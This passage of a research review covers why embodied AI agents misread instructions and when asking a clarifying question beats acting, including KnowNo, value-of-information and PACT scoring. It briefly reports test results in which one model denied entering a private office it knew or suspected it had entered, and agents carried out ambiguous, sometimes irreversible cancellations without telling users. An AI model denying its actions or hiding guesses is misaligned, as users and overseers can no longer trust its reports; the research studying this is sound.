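These figures count requests for clarification from either side as friction, so a good question from Claude could be included. A user who leaves out a detail also may not have assumed that Claude knew it. Someone who asks for "a logo", for example, may not have decided on a colour.

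A version of Claude also did the labelling. Shao and colleagues refined their instructions for each label on ten public conversations until Claude's labels matched their own, but ten is a small sample for a judgement as subtle as who caused a misunderstanding. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), badly worded instructions can put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the chats. The study also excluded Anthropic's agent products, so it covers people who mostly get text back and can reject it before it has any effect.

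### Should a capable listener have guessed?

A sceptic can reply that good listeners infer most of what speakers leave out. The human builders managed with ambiguous phrases and asked about almost none of them. SHRDLU used the arrangement of the blocks to work out which pyramid to move. The annotators of VagueBench knew nothing about the person giving its shortened household orders, but they agreed that the orders were still clear. If an agent fails to "cut the bread" in a kitchen with a knife in plain view, a lack of shared history doesn't explain the failure well. On this argument, the agent needs better inference, which would supply most of the common ground.

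The sceptic is probably right about errors like the one with the bread, because anyone who can see the kitchen has the information needed to carry out the order. The objection is weaker when the missing fact is not in the scene. A clever agent might guess that "my house" is whichever of the three houses contains the player's bed, but it has no comparable clue that the player spent an evening on the flower bed and would hate to lose it.

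In the Ask-to-Act results, GPT-4o fetched the right object far more often with a complete list of the home's contents than with a partial one, given the same worked examples. The model was equally capable in both cases and could ask questions, but with the partial list it had less information to reason from.

The human builders' success also depended on early correction, as well as inference. When a builder misread "the previous one", the mistake did little harm because the architect was watching and the builder had placed only a few blocks. An agent that finishes the whole pool before reporting back gives the player no chance to correct it early. It could instead mark out one edge and ask "like this?" before digging. None of these studies tested whether agents that work this way misread fewer instructions.

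## Whether stronger models misread less

Much of the evidence for the three explanations comes from models that developers have since replaced with far stronger ones. Whether the new models misread fewer instructions depends partly on which explanation is right. A stronger model should see a scene better and infer more from it. But it will keep guessing if its developer still rewards guesses, and however capable it is, it cannot know which of three similar houses belongs to a player who has never told it.

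### What each explanation predicts

If agents misread instructions because they overlook the scene, a clearer view of it should reduce misreadings, even with the same rewards and no extra conversation. If they misread because training rewards attempts, changing the reward should help even when they see nothing new. If they misread because they share too little context with the user, they should do better once they can talk with the user or read a record of their earlier sessions together.

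Researchers have tested each prediction in part. Ramrakhya and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of reward, because they changed what earned a reward but kept the robot's camera the same. White and colleagues varied shared knowledge by hiding instructions from some agents. Chakraborty and colleagues varied perception by giving models a picture of the room, a text list or both. All three changes had the predicted effect, but the studies used different tasks and models, so the effect sizes can't be compared.

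### Giving the agent a better view

The most varied test of perception is in *Claude plays robotics* by Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026). They connected language models to several robots, including a simulated robot dog and a robot arm, and added one visual aid at a time. Most aids did little. For example, depth maps and coloured outlines of objects made almost no difference to the arm's success.

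Two simple aids helped a great deal. A compass, which gave the dog's heading in degrees, improved every model's navigation. For the arm, the researchers added a red X that the model could move around the camera image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. With it, Claude Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. So a better view helps mainly when it shows where things are in relation to the robot.

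Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. A model that relies on words and neglects the scene should do better with descriptions, and the older Claude models did. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, which means they were using information in the images that the descriptions left out. This is fairly good evidence that stronger models have less trouble using what they see. It is weaker evidence about whether they misread instructions less, because the orders were clear and the scores measured progress on the task.

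Reading about a situation is still much easier for a model than acting in it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

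The contrast supports the view that models have the most trouble perceiving the scene, although a model driving a robot also has more to do at once. Better perception wouldn't fix every failure. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations in which it knew or suspected that it had.

### Current models in simulated worlds

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. On each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

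Astra never failed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, or fit a part onto a cart. But in 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. "Put all the laundry from the chair into the washing machine" is no harder to understand than an order to play a melody, so most of these failures probably came from grasping and carrying, though the scores don't separate the causes. Every goal was plain, which left little room for misreading.

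*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the difficulty of movement. Every half second, the model picks a simple skill, such as turning by a given angle or sitting down at a given height, and separate software converts the choice into motion. The simulated body can't lose its balance, though it can walk into a wall. The model has to find an object of a named kind in a house, go to it and, if it is a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it.

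The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1, found the object in 64.9% of episodes and reached it in 42.4%. It sat down in only 16.8% of the episodes that called for sitting. It recognised the object well, since its reports of seeing it came within 5 percentage points of how often the object was in view. The instructions were too simple to misread often, and the models mostly failed because they lost track of where their bodies were and whether they had reached the object.

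The planning model sometimes reported reaching an object that was still far away, and its spatial judgement got worse as the history of the run grew. Siyao and colleagues therefore added a second check, which looks at each proposed action with only a short history and can replace it. Gemma 4 31B reached the object in 27% of 100 test episodes with the check and 2% without it. Runs without the check were also much shorter, presumably because the model often stopped before it had arrived. This seems to be another case of the agent relying on text over the scene, here text from its own notes. However, the check also included a list of things to look for, so the shorter history may not explain all of the improvement.

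Results from commercial games are better but harder to interpret. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that sees only the screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. Some of the gain must come from better reading of instructions. SIMA 1 was limited to the vocabulary of its training annotations, while SIMA 2 can work out that "the house colored like a ripe tomato" is the red one. But the team also changed the underlying model and the training, so the doubled success rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading. Even the human players often ran out of time, some because of slow connections or fiddly controls.

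*SIMA 2* also lists clarifying questions among the agent's new abilities. The success rates measure whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether it asks questions at the right moments. In the final stage of training, the team kept only game tasks that a human could complete within a time limit. This sensibly removes tasks that are too hard, but it also means the agent can't earn reward for recognising an impossible order.

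RoboColiseum, a simulated test for robots, scores instruction following separately from handling objects. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four scored far above specialised robot models on following instructions, with GPT-6 Astra first, but they scored below a specialised model called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Frontier models seem to understand clear instructions better than they can carry them out.

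One demonstration from the same test fits the common-ground explanation. A language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. A person wouldn't have needed the hint, and a user might not think to give it.

### Size and generation

Newer models usually do better, but not at everything. Gemini 2.5 reached the object in 21.6% of HumanCLAW episodes, and Gemini 3.1 reached it about twice as often. Gemma 4 31B, an open model presumably much smaller than the leading commercial ones, reached it in 28.7% of episodes, compared with 13.9% for GPT-5.5 and 8.6% for Claude 4.8. Among the Claude models that Berman and colleagues tested, Opus 4.7 was 24 points better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it was worse at getting around invisible walls, scoring 3% compared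 with 15% for Opus 4.6.

Size helps with some misreadings and not with others. Chakraborty and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with the later and much larger Llama 3.3 70B in VirtualHome. When they added an absent object, such as a printer, to the instruction as a distraction, the small model's goals mentioned 61% of these objects and the large model's only 21%. The large model did no better when they deleted an object that the task needed, such as a washing machine. It restored 47% of these objects, compared with 37% for the small model. In contradictory scenes the two were close, at 66% for the small model and 60% for the large one.

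Some developers' newer models also got worse at holding back in Liu and colleagues' paired tests, even as they got better at doing tasks. But developers can reduce guessing without making a model less capable. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. The test's questions involve no scene and no shared history with a user, so an agent that is more careful about facts may or may not be more careful about which side of the house a player means.

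Pourasghari and colleagues compared models of different generations on their Persian instructions. A newer open model closed most of the gap between their original open model and a much stronger commercial one, so they attribute most of that gap to the original model's age. They also built a step that asks the user a clarifying question, but none of the 39 instructions they used to compare versions of their system was ambiguous, so the comparison couldn't show whether the step works.

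### Does it help to think first?

Extended reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to compare the order with the scene, but its effect on misreadings by Gemini 2.5 Flash was mixed. Reasoning doubled the model's $C_O$ in contradictory VirtualHome scenes, but that score also depends on how many real objects an answer mentions. The table therefore uses $P_O$, the share of the tested absent objects that appeared in the model's goals.

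| Change to the task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction mentions an irrelevant absent object | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Scene uses different names for the objects | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Scene lacks an object the task needs | 39.0% | 50.9% |
| Scene has nothing the task needs | 47.1% | 61.9% |

On this measure, reasoning raised the rate in contradictory scenes by about a third, so the doubling overstates the harm. Reasoning still helped when the task was possible and hurt when it wasn't. A model that reasons about how to complete a task will match "soap" to "detergent" and ignore the printer. If the room has no washing machine, the model may reason its way to assuming there is one. This fits the view that training rewards attempts, but the result comes from only one model, and the pattern was weaker in BEHAVIOR, where reasoning slightly reduced errors when a single object was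 missing.

In contradictory scenes, two small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 barely differed from ordinary models of the same size and family. The reasoning version of Qwen 14B mentioned 70% of the absent objects, and the ordinary version mentioned 71%. The reasoning version was better at ignoring distractors, with an error rate of 51% against 73%.

Berman and colleagues had models steer a robot dog and found that reasoning made little difference for most of them. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 on the navigation tasks with no reasoning, a fixed budget or the highest setting. Mythos Preview was the exception, rising from 40.2 at a low setting to 54.1 at the highest. The researchers suspect that for most models, long deliberation interferes with quick reactions. That might matter less for an agent deciding where to put a pool, which has time to think before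 it digs.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct comparison would give the same tasks to the same model while independently varying perception, reward and dialogue, with two settings for each and eight combinations in all. Each task could have clear, ambiguous, underspecified and infeasible versions. The agent would see either the camera picture alone or the picture plus a full list of objects and their positions. One copy of the model would be trained with reward only for finished tasks. A second copy would also earn reward for useful questions and justified refusals, with a penalty for needless ones. The user would either stay silent or both answer questions and share a record of earlier sessions.

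The researchers would need to count misreadings separately from clumsiness. They could have the agent write down its goal before acting, as Li and colleagues did, and let reliable software carry out the movements, as in HumanCLAW. If $M$ is the share of orders the agent misreads, a simple model of the results is

$$M = m_0 - aP - bR - cD - dRD.$$

The variables $P$, $R$ and $D$ are 1 when the agent has the better view, the new reward and the dialogue, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The error rate with none of them is $m_0$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the reductions from each alone. The last term, $d$, is any extra reduction from having the new reward and the dialogue together. A full analysis would include the other combinations.

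The term $d$ matters because a user who answers questions helps only an agent that asks them. Suppose an agent misreads 40% of orders at the start, 38% with dialogue alone, 35% with the new reward alone and 10% with both. Then $c$ is 2 points, $b$ is 5 and $d$ is 23. Researchers who added only dialogue would conclude that common ground hardly matters, when in fact the agent had never learned to use it. Giving some agents the missing fact without their having to ask, for example in the record of earlier sessions, would help reveal this error.

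The different kinds of order would also help identify why an agent fails. If an agent has a complete list of objects and still plans to use a washing machine that isn't there, poor perception isn't the cause. If it digs beside the wrong house despite having a perfect map, it probably needed to know whose house it was. Changing the reward requires retraining, so outside researchers could run the whole experiment only on models whose weights they can download. The developers would have to run it on the strongest commercial models.

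## When an agent should ask and when it should act

An agent that can ask good questions still has to decide when to ask them. A player who asks for a pool may welcome a question about which side of the house to put it on, but probably not two more about its depth and the colour of the paving. Researchers agree that agents should sometimes ask and sometimes act, but disagree about what an agent should do by default when it has some doubt.

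The case for asking first is that a wrong action can do far more harm than a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a user telling a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Microwaving the metal bowl could start a fire, and one short question would prevent it.

The case for acting first and checking afterwards, as the human builders in Minecraft often did, is that questions interrupt people and many actions are easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research on clarifying questions generally assumed that the conversation ends once the agent acts. That assumption favours asking, because the user then has no chance to correct a wrong guess. A question can also disrupt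 people for longer than it takes them to answer it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older studies which found that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one.

### The rule both sides share

Both positions follow from the same comparison of costs. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability $p$, and a wrong guess takes $C$ seconds to put right. Acting at once then costs $pC$ seconds on average. A question costs the user $q$ seconds for certain and removes a share $s$ of the expected cost of error. Some of that cost may remain, because the agent can misunderstand the answer or carry it out badly. Asking is better when

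$$q + (1-s)\,pC < pC, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad s\,pC > q.$$

The agent should therefore ask when the expected cost of the error that the question removes exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of error and can remove all doubt by asking a question that takes 8 seconds. If the error would be a misplaced block that takes 20 seconds to replace, acting without asking loses $0.3 \times 20 = 6$ seconds on average, so the agent should place the block. If it would be a flood that takes 10 minutes to repair, the average loss is $0.3 \times 600 = 180$ seconds, so the agent should ask.

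The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so it cannot use a single confidence threshold to decide when to ask. Asking becomes worthwhile once the chance of error passes 40% for the block and 1.3% for the flood.

An agent that asks about the block wastes 2 seconds on average, while one that doesn't ask about the flood loses 172 seconds. This supports asking first, unless floods are rare. If an agent places more than 86 such blocks for every possible flood, always asking wastes more time than never asking.

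The share $s$ matters as much as the size of the error, because when $s$ is close to zero, asking wastes time even if the error would be a disaster. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a household test in which the model left a tap running over a closed drain until water pooled on the floor. Asking first would probably not have helped, because the model seems to have neglected the tap rather than misread an order.

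### Putting a value on a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general version of the rule for an agent that can choose between several actions and several questions. The agent has a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean, $\theta$. The best it can expect from acting now is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a),$$

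where $U(\theta,a)$ is how good action $a$ is if the user means $\theta$. After an answer $y$, the belief changes to $b_y$. The *value of information* of a question $k$ is the average improvement that its answers bring:

$$\text{VoI}(k) = \sum_y P(y \mid k, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The agent asks the question whose benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, and asks nothing if no question's benefit exceeds its burden. A question has no benefit if the agent would take the same action whatever the answer.

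Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and simulate the user's answers. They tested the method on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping, and a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. But they also supplied the value of each outcome and the penalty for each question, whereas a player who asks for a pool doesn't tell the agent how much the flower bed is worth.

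Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extended the calculation to include corrections. Their system, REVOIR, predicts how the user would respond to an action as well as to a question, since either response can provide information. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

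In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked less often as the researchers increased their reasoning effort. However, the users in these tests were language models, so the researchers represented the burden of interrupting them only as a number in a formula.

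### KnowNo

The cost rule needs an estimate of $p$, and a language model's stated confidence is often a poor one. Ren and colleagues avoid relying on it directly. Their method, KnowNo, uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that checks a model's scores against past cases where the right answer is known. It works in six steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the order, then writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
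2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Comparing single letters avoids penalising an action for having a long description.
3. Before using the robot, the researchers collect a *calibration set*, 400 example situations in which they have marked the right option. For each one they calculate a gap, which is 1 minus the score of the right option. A large gap means that the model underrated the right answer.
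4. They choose an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$ and sort the $N$ gaps from smallest to largest. The cutoff $\hat q$ is the gap in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. With 400 examples and a 15% failure rate, this is the 341st.
5. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a score of at least $1-\hat q$, which is the *conformal threshold*.
6. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. If more than one survives, or none does, it asks a person to choose.

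The guarantee is that the surviving set $S$ contains the right option $y$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$P(y \in S) \geq 1 - \epsilon.$$

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its gap is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among them. The probability that it falls within the first 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or about 85%, and whenever it does, the right option passes the cutoff. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues also tighten the cutoff slightly to allow for the chance that a particular set of 400 examples is unrepresentative.

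Suppose the calibration gives a cutoff of 0.80, so an option needs a score of at least 0.20. The agent considers four places for the pool, and option E scores 0.02.

| Place for the pool | Score | Survives at 0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The side with the front door | 0.55 | yes |
| B. The side facing the player | 0.25 | yes |
| C. The side facing the agent | 0.12 | no |
| D. Beside the neighbour's house | 0.06 | no |

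Two options remain, so the agent asks whether the player means the side with the door or the side facing them. For a player who will accept more failures, the threshold might be 0.30. Only the first option would then remain, and the agent would start digging. For a player who will accept fewer failures, the threshold might be 0.10, which would add the third option to the question.

Ren and colleagues tested a real robot arm that sorted toy food. They set a target success rate of 75%, and the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method using the same scores needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well.

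The guarantee holds even for a weak model, but a weak model has to ask for help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo asked 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the answer letters D and E regardless of what they stood for, KnowNo had to ask 86% of the time to reach the same planning success. Both models are old, and current ones would presumably need less help. Someone who prefers agents to act and then check could fairly object to a robot that interrupts this often.

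### What the guarantee assumes

The central assumption is that the calibration examples and the new situations are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A player could easily break this assumption. If the 400 examples come from an empty test world with one house, they are of little use for predicting the agent's scores in a crowded village.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied conformal prediction to language models that grade summaries, calibrating on one collection of summaries and testing on another. Most combinations missed the 90% coverage target.

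One remedy gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new case. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this consistently came closer to the target on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. But according to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the weighting does nothing if the inputs stay the same while the scores or right answers change. This could happen if a second player takes over and gives the same orders, but uses "in front of" to mean a different side of the house.

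KnowNo also depends on an accurate text description of the scene, a robot that can carry out the chosen action, and a person who answers correctly. If the description leaves out the flower bed, none of the options will mention it, and the software may choose one that destroys the flowers without asking.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee treats all errors as equally serious. An agent that is right 85% of the time meets the same guarantee whether its errors misplace blocks or cause floods. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, and *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* cites a proof that no method can make it hold exactly for every kind of case without further assumptions. A designer could calibrate separately for dangerous actions, with a smaller $\epsilon$. That would bring KnowNo closer to the cost rule, but it would require collecting enough examples of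 dangerous orders.

### Choosing questions by information gain

KnowNo decides when to ask, and its question simply lists the surviving options. Several newer methods also try to choose the most informative question. They measure the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal $G$ by its *entropy*,

$$H(G) = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g).$$

Four equally likely places for a pool give an entropy of 2 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question $Q$ is the average fall in entropy once the answer $A$ arrives:

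$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x, Q, A)\big],$$

where $x$ is everything the agent has seen and heard so far. If two of the four places are in the front garden and two are in the back, asking "front or back?" gains 1 bit. Asking the player to pick one of the four gains 2.

Real users can have so many possible goals that an agent can't calculate this exactly. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead trained a small model to ask useful questions on an agent's behalf. In training they knew the user's true goal $G^*$, a text of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), and rewarded the model by

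$$R = \frac{1}{L}\big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\big].$$

The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal easier to predict. Staying silent earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than zero. The simulated user gave details only in response to specific questions, to keep the model from earning rewards by asking vague ones.

Deng and colleagues tested the model on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It could step in after the agent had used a software tool and seen the result. With the model, the average success rate of five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps. An untrained model nearly five times as large asked more than twice as many questions, and the average success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%.

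As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions the agent could ask, its success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges clutter the history the agent has to read.

Missing information was also a small part of these agents' difficulties. One agent succeeded at 15.4% of tasks when instructions were vague and 18% when the user's full intent was stated from the start. When the trained model asked questions, the agent succeeded at 17.8%. This closed nearly all of the gap, but the agent still failed more than 80% of tasks.

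Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that information gain ignores the consequences of a wrong guess. Suppose a player is equally likely to want any of eight colours for the paving, and has a 70% chance of wanting the pool in one place and a 30% chance of wanting it in another. Asking about the colour gains 3 bits, while asking about the place gains only 0.88. But if a wrong colour takes 5 seconds to change and a wrong place takes 10 minutes to repair, the colour question saves about 4 seconds on average and the place question saves 180. An agent that maximises information gain would still ask about the colour. The training reward that Deng and colleagues used has a related weakness, because it includes no penalty for taking up the user's time.

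An agent can often get information without asking. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) built a robot that follows orders such as "bring me that cup". It turns towards the speaker's voice, looks at where the person is pointing, and asks a single question only if it still can't identify the object. It did about 1.3 times as well as methods that had neither sound location nor questions when the user was in view, and twice as well when the user was out of view. The two features were tested together, so it's unclear how much the question contributed.

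### Doubt about the order and doubt about the action

An agent may be unsure because the instruction is vague or because the next action is difficult. Asking the user can clarify a vague instruction, but it usually can't make a difficult action easier. An agent with only one confidence score can't tell which problem it has.

Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers at every step. *Action confidence*, $c_t$, is its estimate of how likely the next action is to help complete the task. *Request uncertainty*, $u_t$, is 0 if the order specifies everything, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent writes $u_t$ before choosing an action and must ask for clarification if $u_t$ is 0.5 or higher. In the cost rule, $u_t$ estimates how much of the possible error a question could remove.

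The test used text versions of a household and an online shop, with details removed from half the tasks, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these, it received the full order. Matsnev scored the five models with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of questions that concerned vague orders, with recall $R$, the share of vague orders that the agent asked about:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

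In the household, the average F1 was 0.68, which was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. In the shop it was 0.46.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Half the orders were vague, so an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because always asking would be right only half the time. On average, the models chose correctly between asking and acting in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks. Accuracy on the shopping tasks ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-120B to 72% for GLM-4.7.

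The models also used the scale differently. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of vague household orders that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%. DeepSeek's model did best at the higher threshold, with an F1 of 0.88. A $u_t$ of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of misreading the order, so an agent can't use it directly as $p$ in the cost rule.

Reporting two separate confidence scores instead of one lowered average success across the paper's five tests from 28.6% to 27.0%. On tasks that only the single-score agent completed, Matsnev found that the two-score agent had often spent much of its reasoning on whether the order was vague and little on what to do.

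### PACT's score for asking

If a robot can improve its results by asking constantly, accuracy alone is a poor measure of it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a score that takes both into account. They studied a robot that helps a simulated person at home over several days, with 12 chances to help each day. At each one, it can act or first ask what the person wants. The score is

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{ask rate}},$$

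where the ask rate is the average number of questions per step.

A robot that is 90% accurate and asks a question every second step scores $0.9/1.5 = 0.60$. A robot that is 70% accurate and never asks scores 0.70, so it ranks higher. Even a perfectly accurate robot that asked every second step would rank below it, with a score of 0.67.

To see whether this weighting is right, compare the time that each robot costs its user, with 8 seconds for a question as before.

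| | 70% accurate, never asks | 90% accurate, asks every second step |
|---|---|---|
| PACT score | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average cost per step if an error takes 20 seconds to fix | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Average cost per step if an error takes 10 minutes to fix | 180 seconds | 64 seconds |

With 20-second errors, the robots are equally good. With worse errors, the robot that asks is better, and with floods it is much better. The PACT score ranks the robot that asks lower in every case because the formula doesn't include the size of an error.

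The formula also makes questions harder to justify as a robot improves, even though each question still takes 8 seconds of the user's time. An additional question raises the robot's score, $U$, only if it adds more than $U$ correct actions on average. A robot that scores 0.70 must therefore gain more than 0.7 correct actions per additional question, while one that scores 0.20 needs to gain only more than 0.2.

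He and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalizes every question equally. It also penalizes every error equally, which seems to be the bigger problem. The score is reasonable for comparing robots that do many small jobs where mistakes are easily corrected, but it could lead a developer to choose the wrong robot for jobs where a mistake does lasting damage.

One of the methods they tested is closer to the cost rule. It learns from separate costs for questions and errors, and asks when its output for "ask" exceeds the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error. With the earlier figures, that threshold would be 0.4 for the block and 0.013 for the flood.

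Their main method uses reinforcement learning with fixed rewards: 1 for correctly acting without a question, $-1$ for wrongly doing so, $1-c$ for a needed question and $-c$ for an unneeded one, where $c$ is the cost of asking. If the chance of error is $p$, asking earns $p-c$ on average and acting earns $1-2p$. Asking is therefore better only when

$$p > \frac{1+c}{3}.$$

Even if asking carries no penalty, this reward favours acting whenever the chance of error is below a third. An agent with a 30% chance of causing a flood would learn to act without asking.

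In the experiments, versions that could ask questions generally helped more accurately than versions that couldn't. The two methods just described combined high accuracy with relatively few questions, and they often asked a lot at first and less later, as they learned the person's habits. This learning is another reason to ask early. If one answer about which house is "mine" prevents errors in ten later orders, an 8-second question can be worthwhile even if each mistake wastes only 20 seconds. The argument is weaker if the player would correct the first mistake anyway, because the correction would teach the agent the same thing.

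### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about whether an error can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by their effect on the world, from those that change nothing to those that are impossible or impractical to reverse. Designers could label an agent's commands this way in advance, so that the agent asks before irreversible ones without having to estimate how many seconds would be lost. But the same command can be easy to undo at one moment and hard at another. A misplaced block takes 20 seconds to replace in an empty field and much longer once a wall has been built on it.

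Waiting for an answer can also do damage. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested agents that watch over a simulated home and must decide whether to step in. They generally stepped in wrongly more often than they failed to step in, but one model, Gemma, often did nothing when it should have acted. If water is already spreading across the floor, asking takes 8 seconds of the user's time, and the water can ruin more in the meantime. Shutting off the water first is probably better, since anyone can turn it back on. But even that may be the wrong response, as when the best model in the test shut off the water after taking a picture of a tipped-over can.

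The case for acting and checking also depends on the user noticing mistakes early. Suppose a misplaced block takes 20 seconds to replace if the player sees it at once, but 10 minutes if they have already built over it. If the player misses one such mistake in 50, the average time to fix an error rises from 20 seconds to about 32. With a 30% chance of error, acting then adds about 9.5 seconds of repair time on average, so asking the 8-second question becomes faster.

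Agents can't be relied on to tell users when they have guessed. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined requests, such as cancellations, that matched more than one record. Agents went ahead more often when the action could be undone, which is sensible if the user finds out in time. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted in one version of the test told the user in at most half of those cases. When Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible action, its final message mentioned the other match 63% of the time, but by then the cancellation had gone through.

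The third issue is how well an agent can estimate its own uncertainty. GPT-5.1's confidence was higher than its success rate on every test Matsnev ran, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. Better estimates can also take time. In *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025), three small models debated whether an order was ambiguous. The debates raised one model's detection rate from 28% to 77% but lowered another's from 80% to 48%. They took 22 to 28 seconds on average, longer than it takes to replace the block.

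Overconfidence does the most harm when the stakes are moderate. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of error when the real chance is 30%. It will still ask about the flood, because even a 5% chance of losing 10 minutes is an expected loss of 30 seconds. It will also place the block without asking, rightly, because a mistake there takes only 20 seconds to fix. But if an error takes a minute to fix, the agent will calculate an expected loss of 3 seconds instead of 18, so it will act when it should ask.

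## The view that errors drive users away

The rule for deciding when to ask counts only the time it takes to put an error right. If a misplaced pool also makes the player give up on the agent, the error costs more, because the player loses the help the agent would have given later. Suppose a wrong guess takes $C$ seconds to repair and makes the user leave with probability $\ell$, and a user who leaves loses $F$ seconds of future help. The full cost of the error is then

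$$C + \ell F.$$

If a misplaced block takes 20 seconds to replace, an 8-second question is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 40%. But suppose the agent would save the player an hour over the coming weeks, and each mistake carries a 1% chance that the player stops using it. The expected time lost to an error then rises from 20 seconds to 56, and asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 14%.

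If errors drive users away, $\ell$ is large. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments in which people watched a machine make mistakes and then decided whether to rely on it. Few of these experiments involved games.

### Betting against a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In one, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. A model predicted the same outcomes from the same data.

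The researchers varied what people saw before choosing. Some saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each of ten predictions that came close enough to the truth.

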